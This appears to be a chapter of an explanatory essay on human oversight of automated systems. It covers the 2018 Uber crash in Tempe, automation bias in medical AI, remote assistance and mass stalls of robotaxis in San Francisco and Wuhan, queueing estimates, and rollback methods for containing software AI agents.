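She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

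The paper's argument rests on general findings about memory and attention, not on measurements of how often takeovers fail. It describes conditions in which one would expect them to fail, most of which were present in a car in Arizona 35 years later.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

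| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes she is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
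| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, can no longer steer round her, and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

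The sensors worked throughout. But each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second suppression because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or applying the brakes very abruptly, the software waited while it rechecked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act. It did not alert her when the wait began. After that second, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact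 less severe.

By a rough calculation, even without the suppression, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within the software's limits on force and abruptness. With the looser limit on abruptness that Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been in the low twenties. To avoid her, the car needed to recognise the danger earlier, or something else had to stop it.

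Volvo had built such a mechanism into the car, a standard collision-avoidance system that could detect pedestrians, warn the driver and brake. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre, Thatcham Research, recreated the crash on a test track, where an ordinary Volvo of the same model either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

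The operator could have prevented the crash too. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond. But the operator's phone was streaming a television programme for the whole trip, and she spent about a third of her driving time looking down towards it. On an earlier lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times in all.

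Until the previous autumn, each car had carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events. Uber gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars, but this also removed the only colleague who might have seen the phone. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. The company had no safety division, and Arizona did not assess testing plans before allowing tests on its roads.

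The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's behaviour and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year, even though it rarely checked. A company that sees this happen repeatedly should not treat an attentive operator as a dependable safeguard, even if streaming a television programme is misconduct rather than the problem Bainbridge described, in which people try to pay attention and cannot.

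Uber's software relied on the operator in emergencies, while the operator relied on the software. When testing resumed nine months later, Uber had put a second employee back in the car and was monitoring operators' attention in real time. It had also resolved the technical conflict that had kept Volvo's system off, by changing its radar frequencies and settling which braking command took priority.

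### Catching a machine's wrong advice

A doctor who reviews an AI system's suggestions has more time than the operator in Tempe and actively examines every case. But the doctor may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

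These differences are very large, but they compare good advice with bad advice. No group read the same images unaided, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from bad advice misleading readers and how much from readers not having a correct suggestion to help them. Users would also probably stop trusting a system eventually if it was wrong 30 per cent of the time.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made the missing comparison, using a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often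 when using AI.

In another 14 cases, the AI had marked something suspicious in a healthy woman. Readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of these women with AI, compared with 21 per cent without it. Both results would follow if the readers had become less inclined to recall anyone in the second round, so the lack of AI marks on the missed cancers may not account for the whole drop in detection. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers described the work as a pilot and suggested that manufacturers concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms.

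False alarms mislead beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan clearly normal 23 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent without AI. Very experienced readers did so 63 per cent of the time in both conditions. These percentages come from only 30 readings per group, but they suggest why expertise may help more against false alarms than against missed findings. An expert can examine the spot an alarm marks and reject the alarm, but has no marked spot to check when the AI misses something.

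Training people about AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the gap on them was about 28 points.

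A warning attached to the advice can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a similar trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the judgements of three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the rating also comes from language models, it would help least with mistakes that all the models make.

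### When people did catch the error

Doctors did much better in an experiment reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In a simulated hospital ward, 38 intensive-care doctors examined a mannequin, read the patient's chart and chose doses of two treatments for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. After choosing, they saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, and said whether they would stop each one if a machine were about to carry it out.

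The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 per cent counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. In half of the unsafe cases, an actor playing the nurse then tried to change their minds and succeeded 5 per cent of the time.

Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, nobody hurried the doctors, and they knew that no one had yet tested the system prospectively on patients. They had also examined the patient and committed to their own dose, which they could compare with the recommendation. A hospital could copy that last feature, but its doctors would then save little time by using the AI.

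The doctors also stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations. Suppose a real system gave unsafe advice once in 100 cases and doctors stopped its recommendations at the same rates. In 1,000 cases, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe recommendations and 287 of the 990 safe ones. After stopping about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one, they would probably trust the system more and then miss more of its errors.

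Chemical engineers usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk by a factor of 10. The intensive-care doctors reduced unsafe treatment by a factor of about 6 on their own, or 12 counting calls for senior help. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions, so they reduced these errors by a factor of less than 2. The doctors and radiologists were all qualified specialists, so a company can't assume that having an expert sign off each decision is a working safeguard.

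### Do people lose the skill?

The reviewers in these experiments could do the task without the machine because they had learned to do it without it. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the video. A 2025 study in Poland compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent interval for the drop is about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

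The study was observational and patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so other explanations are possible. Once the centres had AI, the patients examined without it may have differed from earlier patients, or the doctors may have been busier. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had become used to prompts. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026), a commentary, advises caution and describes the possible effect as a change in doctors' behaviour. Whether doctors lost skill or changed their behaviour matters in practice, because a doctor can change a habit of attention faster than relearn a skill.

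Researchers in Norway have since studied the question prospectively, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Their trial included doctors with different levels of experience and measured how often these doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. According to the paper, there is little evidence on whether doctors gain or lose skill over time, and some studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on the gains in detection reported in randomised trials.

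A hospital whose AI always works might never notice a loss of this kind. The loss would matter when the AI is unavailable and the hospital needs its doctors to be as good as they were before.

### Remote assistance

Companies that run driverless cars no longer need a person in each car to watch the road. When a car is stuck, or its software cannot reliably work out how to proceed, the car contacts a remote assistant. The assistant might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way round an obstacle, but the car's software normally keeps control of the steering and brakes.

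Remote assistance avoids asking a person to watch an uneventful road for hours, but the car must first detect that it needs help. Uber's software did not identify an emergency in Tempe until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a remote assistant to help.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office's report on their answers, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), gives these figures for latency, the delay in communication between the car and the remote assistant.

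| Company | Average one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 | Not stated |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | 150 within the US, 250 overseas | Not stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 |

The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. At 30 mph, a car travels about 6.7 metres during a signal's half-second round trip to one of Waymo's overseas assistants. That delay could be disastrous for someone steering the car, but it hardly matters to someone advising a stationary car, because understanding the scene takes much longer. Delay therefore matters most for Tesla, which gave no figure for it and whose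 staff can drive cars remotely at up to 10 mph.

Several companies said that if a car cannot reach its assistant in time, it seeks a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. The car must do this without the assistant's help.

Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of its assistants are in the Philippines and that a specially trained team in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police. The overseas assistants need a local driving licence but not an American one. All assistants at the other companies held US licences, except a few at Motional who could not get one because of a disability. A licence is a weak test for this job, since it doesn't show that someone can interpret a street through a car's cameras. But assistants need to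 know the traffic law where the cars drive, including the rules for passing a school bus.

All seven companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, so final authority rests with the software. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an incident that casts doubt on this, in which NTSB investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. A car can reject advice that conflicts with what it has detected, such as a suggestion to drive into a wall. It is much less able to judge the answer to a question it sent because its software was uncertain.

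None of the companies disclosed how often their cars need help. The report suggests that frequent requests would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo's staffing figures do limit how much help its cars can be getting. Axios reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. If every car were on the road and every assistant were constantly busy, cars would get an average of 1.4 minutes of help per hour. People therefore guide these cars for only a small part of the average trip, but this average doesn't show what happens when many cars call at once.

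A low number of requests for help could mean that the cars rarely get into difficulty or that they often fail to recognise it, so it would not prove that they are safe. A regulator would also need to know how many incidents occurred without a request, how long assistants took to answer, and how often they were wrong. When the report came out on 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was preparing legislation with reporting requirements.

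### The dispatcher's job

The parcel company can give its dispatcher a job that a person can do. A van stopped at the decision line can send the dispatcher a request for help and wait for the answer. If a van stops on the rails anyway, an alarm should sound in the control room, and the dispatcher's screen should show the name of the crossing and the signaller's number. The dispatcher should be allowed to call without first finding a manager. A law or company rule that merely requires "human oversight" does not guarantee any of this.

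Practice is harder to arrange. If a van gets stuck on the rails once a year and eight dispatchers share the work equally, each will deal with a real case about once in eight years. The company could stage false alarms, but Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing the failure rate makes operators distrust the system. Announced drills avoid this problem, and the company can time each of the four steps during a drill to check whether they fit within *T*.

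If the next train is only two and a half minutes away, the dispatcher has 30 seconds to act, because the signaller needs two minutes' warning. Even the quick dispatcher needed 100 seconds, so the van would have to alert the signalling system directly.

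## What happens when many units need help at once?

A dispatcher who needs 100 seconds to deal with a stranded van can look after forty vans if they get into trouble one at a time. But if a satellite signal fault makes all forty lose their position within the same minute, a dispatcher working alone would finish with the last van after 67 minutes. If that van is on the rails, the dispatcher would call the signaller about an hour too late.

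A company that sets its staffing by the average number of calls, plus a margin for chance, assumes that the calls are independent. If they are, some vans need help while others don't, and the total stays fairly steady. An event that affects every van can make them all call at once. This is a common-cause failure of the vans, and the staff they all rely on for help can still work but have far too many calls to handle.

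A taxi company with human drivers is less exposed to many cars needing help at once, because each car already has a driver who can help. Driverless fleets save money by sharing a few helpers among many cars, so their operators need to know how many cars can get stuck at the same time.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation helped black out nearly a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo robotaxis spent at least some time driving in the affected area. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing, and it stays stopped until the answer arrives.

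On 9 January, a Waymo representative cited trade secrets in declining to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed some figures in a filing to the state regulator. The city responded in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency management departments.

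| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | Some signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2.20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation have to move a Waymo car out of the way | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo's own facilities lose power, and it starts returning cars to the depot | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
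| 5.14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5.43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a street near a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
| 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of obstructing cars than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

Waymo wrote in its first public explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation had created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

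According to the filing, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and more than 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times. Both KQED and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describe the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is nearly twice the number of cars in the area, because each car stopped about twice on average. Waymo also says that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge.

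The city's account describes how the stops affected other people. Its records contain 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven, a stationary Waymo car blocked public transport, and one of the delayed vehicles lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

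The two accounts conflict on a few points. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved. The city documented at least four such incidents and thinks it missed others because its staff had more urgent work than keeping records. The city also concedes that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Data on where each car stopped and for how long would help settle this, but Waymo treats them as confidential.

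Waymo's filing denied that the evening had raised any safety or reliability issue for the regulator to address in that proceeding, which is hard to reconcile with an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, was more open about the long hotline waits and said the company "did not perform well" (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*).

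Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and he called the episode an "operational management failure". Each car requested help and waited, as its designers intended. Testing one car at one dark signal would have revealed no fault.

### Seventy assistants and three thousand cars

A simple queueing calculation shows how this can happen. The figures of 70 assistants on duty and a fleet of 3,000 cars come from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The other inputs are illustrative assumptions.

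| | Requests per minute |
|---|---|
| Capacity: 70 assistants, one minute per request | 70 |
| Ordinary demand: 3,000 cars, each asking once every two hours | 25 |
| Added by the blackout: 800 cars, each meeting a dark signal every three minutes and asking at three in ten | 80 |
| Total demand during the blackout | 105 |

By a standard call-centre formula, 35 assistants would be enough on an ordinary day, and only about one request in 25 would have to wait. But that formula assumes that cars request help independently. When the signals go out, the backlog starts growing by 35 requests a minute, even with all 70 assistants working.

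The queue does not grow forever, because a stopped car meets no more signals. Suppose the assistants answer the 25 ordinary requests each minute first, which leaves 45 answers a minute for the blackout. A moving car in the dark area asks about once every ten minutes, so 450 moving cars use up those answers. The other 350 are stopped at any moment, and each request takes 350/45, or nearly eight minutes. If the assistants answered in order of arrival instead, cars in cities with working traffic lights would also wait.

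The result depends heavily on how long each answer takes. If ordinary requests and those from dark, crowded junctions all take two minutes, capacity falls to 35 answers a minute, leaving only 10 a minute for the blackout. About 100 cars then keep moving while 700 stand still, each waiting around 70 minutes per request.

The example assumes far more crossings than the real fleet made. Eight hundred cars that each met a signal every three minutes would make about 267 crossings a minute. The real fleet's 7,000 crossings, if spread evenly from noon to 6 p.m., come to about 20 a minute. Seventy assistants who needed one minute per answer could have handled 20 extra requests a minute. So either the requests were heavily bunched around 5 p.m., or the answers took much longer than a minute, or far fewer than 70 people were free to give them. Waymo's filing doesn't include the number of requests or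 the response times, so outsiders can't tell which mattered most.

### How waiting cars block one another

Cars on a street queue behind one another, so their delays can add up, but the calculation treats each car separately. Suppose five robotaxis queue at a dark signal, each has to ask for help when it reaches the stop line, and each answer takes eight minutes. The fifth car crosses after 40 minutes, though its own request took only eight. Human drivers behind it wait as long unless they can get around. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) quotes Sam Gebler, president of the city's firefighters' union, who has seen the cars travel in long lines. If the first doesn't know what to do, he said, "the rest turn into paperweights".

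A late answer may also be useless. An assistant may confirm that the junction is clear, but cross traffic can change that within seconds, and the car may have to request help again. Tow trucks and roadside staff also have to get through the traffic jam that the stalled cars are helping to cause.

According to SFCTA's summary of the March hearing, Waymo said the surge in assistance requests had also delayed answers on the first responder hotline. The dispatchers knew which cars were blocking an ambulance or a fire engine, so their calls were the most important for Waymo to answer. Each of these effects adds to the time that one stopped car requires, and in the example, doubling that time increased the wait from eight minutes to more than an hour.

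### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

More assistants would have helped in San Francisco, but they might have made no difference in the Chinese city of Wuhan. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across the city. The first public reports reached the police at 8.57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and the authorities and Apollo Go sent people to the scene. Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. Nobody was hurt, although online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of them.

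Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road one evening. Customer service did not answer his calls, and the app still showed the trip as active. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. A trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours.

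The police attributed the outage to a suspected system failure, a description too broad to identify the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's central computers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports a similar view from industry analysts, who suggested that a fault in cloud communication or in the system's algorithms had triggered a "safe stop" designed without enough thought for mass failures. These outsiders drew their inferences in the first days after the outage, while the investigation was still open.

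Wang's article reports that Lu's car left the main carriageway after its emergency call system finally responded. This fits Zhu's explanation, because it suggests that the car could still drive and was waiting for an instruction. In terms of the queueing example, demand for help rose while capacity fell to nearly zero. The only remedy is a response the car can carry out alone, and Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside.

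### The Fourth of July

Unlike the blackout, San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks were scheduled in advance. On 4 July 2026, crowds gathered to watch a display launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars then got stuck in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge. Some ran out of battery power while waiting, and tow trucks had to remove them. More than 30 blocked the event's only parking area for hours. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state that stationary cars had blocked key streets and trapped the shuttle buses.

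Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and spoke of "several" vehicles. Waymo was certainly not the only cause of the jam. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, notes that more people came than the city had expected, many of them in their own cars. Part of the case against Waymo comes from Uber, a competitor, as the title suggests. Most likely, ordinary congestion stopped the robotaxis, which then made it worse.

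Many people in the area also lost mobile phone service. Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection cannot get help. He added that even if the cars were connected, Waymo's few dozen assistants could not free 100 of them at once. The reports do not establish how many cars lost their connection.

| | San Francisco, December 2025 | Wuhan, March 2026 | San Francisco, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
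| Shared cause | A power cut that darkened traffic signals | A suspected system failure | Crowds and traffic after a fireworks display |
| What ran short | Assistants' time | Probably the connection to the company | Road space and battery charge, perhaps also phone signal |
| Scale | 1,593 long stops among 829 cars | At least 100 cars | Dozens of cars |
| Could the operator foresee it? | The type of event, but not the date | The type of event, but not the date | Yes, including the date |

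Waymo's main repairs after December concerned dark traffic signals, which the reports of 4 July do not mention. Its cars were still exposed to a different event, which affected many of them at once. Empty batteries also made the problem harder to solve, because a remote assistant's advice cannot move a car without power. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that Waymo employees and local authorities, particularly the fire department, took several hours to clear the streets.

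### Firefighters as roadside assistance

On both occasions in San Francisco, city firefighters ended up moving cars. According to SFMTA, firefighters first walk up to the car and try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company's representative cannot move the car remotely, the firefighters may drive it away themselves.

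Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, complained that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". SFCTA records that Waymo agreed at the March hearing that the cars relied too much on responders. The problem predated December. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, totaling 38 minutes, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

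The mayor became part of the fallback again during the blackout. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that he began texting the locations of obstructing cars to Waymo's co-chief executive at 5.46 p.m., starting with one in the path of a fire engine. She replied with a thumbs-up. At 8.24 p.m. she wrote that her teams had cleared all the locations before 7 and had been supposed to tell him. This improvised link probably got some cars moved sooner, but it occupied the mayor during an emergency, and a city can't run it for several robotaxi companies at once.

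Responders are a poor fallback mainly because the event that leaves many units needing help also makes responders busy. The fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from that Saturday morning, 58 per cent more than its daily average, as people got stuck in lifts and power cuts set off alarms. The emergency line received about 40 per cent more calls than usual, few of which concerned robotaxis. Yet over roughly five hours, the hotline calls took up the equivalent of half of one dispatcher's time. The fire department would not qualify as an independent layer of protection for a robotaxi fleet under the chemical engineers' rule for backups, because it has less spare capacity in the emergencies when the fleet needs it.

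The numbers in December were small, and no source attributes a death to the delays. An earthquake would be harder to handle. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that a natural disaster could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen. A disaster could close roads and disable the phones that responders use to report a blocked road.

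### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to reduce how often the cars request help. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which lets the cars there attribute dark signals to the outage and send fewer requests. In the queueing example, if cars requested help at one in ten dark signals instead of three in ten, total demand would fall to about 52 requests a minute and no lasting backlog would form.

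Letting the cars act without an assistant's approval removes a safety check. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued after the blackout that the cars could have resolved the jams if Waymo had let them do this. He may be right, but that depends on how often an assistant rightly tells a car not to go. If this happens once in 10,000 requests, dropping the check adds little risk. If it happens once in 100, dropping the check at the example's rate of 80 requests a minute would allow a bad crossing nearly every minute. Waymo's filing does not give the figure.

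A car can also stop waiting for help and pull over, as Aurora (2026) says its driverless lorries would do on a freeway. It may still need help afterwards, but it is no longer stopped in a traffic lane. City streets have fewer places to pull over, and a car has to reach one before traffic blocks it in.

Triage means first helping the stopped cars that cause the most harm. A car in front of a fire station should come before one beside a quiet kerb, and the first car in a line should come before those behind it, because helping it may free them all. Waymo told the city that it had created such a system. Triage needs no extra assistants, but somebody has to know what each car is blocking, and the low-priority cars wait longer. Triage would also work better with a separate team for the hotline, so that requests from cars cannot delay calls from dispatchers.

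Adding staff is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. In the example, it would take 35 more assistants just to stop the backlog from growing, and they would have little to do for most of the year. Sharing assistants among cities reduces the cost, since blackouts rarely hit two cities at once, but it does not help when a software fault affects the whole fleet. Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the March hearing that the company can add assistants when demand rises. Cooper could not say how many staff the company had added for surges.

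The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only the American team that handles collisions could move a stopped car remotely. That team is included in the 70 assistants, so fewer than 70 people could move a car that cannot use advice.

Withdrawing cars before they get stuck reduces the number of requests for help. In the example, the assistants can keep 450 cars moving in the dark area whether the company leaves 450 there or 800. The other 350 would be stuck at junctions, so parking them early would lose almost no rides. Timing matters because a car driving to a depot also has to cross dark signals. In December, the city received most of its reports after Waymo had suspended service, and some of the company's own facilities had no power. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals,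 which should let it act earlier.

Waymo withdrew sooner on 18 November 2026, when a storm flooded streets in the Bay Area. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. At least two cars still got stuck, one of them at a flooded junction. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars caused traffic jams. This looks much better than December, though a flood and a blackout pose different problems. The pause also left passengers without their rides in bad weather. Those who switched to ordinary cars may have been less safe, since Waymo says its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries in San Francisco than human drivers do.

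If people on the spot can move a car without first contacting the company, they avoid the queue. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles. But firefighters who are moving cars can't do other work, and a control that is easy for them to use may also be easy for a thief. The company could station its own recovery staff around the city, and would then be paying for its own cars' failures, but those staff would have to get through the same traffic.

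A direct link to the emergency services could keep some cars out of the way. During the blackout, the city sent robotaxi companies messages at 5.32 and 5.37 p.m. to avoid the area around a fire. A Waymo car still blocked a fire crew on its way to the fire. The emergency management and fire departments want such messages to go straight into Waymo's software. Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing, though he promised an open line of communication for large events. Automatic links also have drawbacks. Both sides must maintain them, a mistaken message could close streets to the whole fleet, and a network failure could cut the link when the city most needs it.

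The parcel company can apply the same reasoning to its forty vans at little expense. It could let a van pass the decision line at a crossing only while a dispatcher is free to help, though this would make some parcels late on busy afternoons. If every van then lost track of its position at once, most would be waiting somewhere harmless, and the dispatcher would first deal with the one van on the rails.

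## Can AI agents that act through software be contained in the same way?

The parcel company could give much of its office work to an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses each action and carries it out through other software. Such an agent will sometimes fail, as a van does. Rollback can repair many of the agent's mistakes, although it cannot help a van on the rails. Keeping good backups would mostly contain an agent whose actions could all be reversed, but many of the jobs a company wants an agent to do, such as writing to customers, have effects that no backup can reverse.

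### Checkpoints, transactions and compensating actions

Rollback relies on checkpoints, which are saved copies of a system's state. The time between checkpoints determines how much work a rollback loses. With hourly checkpoints, a rollback loses half an hour of work on average, including any work that was good.

A transaction is a group of changes that a database applies either completely or not at all. If an agent moves a parcel from one van's list to another's, the transaction contains both the removal and the addition. Until the agent commits the transaction, other users normally see neither change, and if the agent crashes first, the database discards both. An uncommitted transaction is probably the closest software equivalent of an empty lay-by, because the agent can stop partway without harming anyone. But the database may have to prevent other users from changing the same records while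 the transaction is open, so transactions are poorly suited to waiting an hour for a language model to work.

For longer jobs, engineers use a saga, a method that *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) credits to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. A saga divides the job into steps (*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, ...) that commit separately. Each step has a compensating action (*C*₁, *C*₂, *C*₃, ...) that counteracts it. If *T*₄ fails, the system runs *C*₃, then *C*₂, then *C*₁, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that opened a customer account and then placed an order in it has to cancel the order before closing the account.

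A compensating action adds a new event rather than restoring the earlier state, as a refund adds a second entry to a bank statement. It can also fail. If three compensating actions each work 99 per cent of the time, independently, all three work about 97 per cent of the time.

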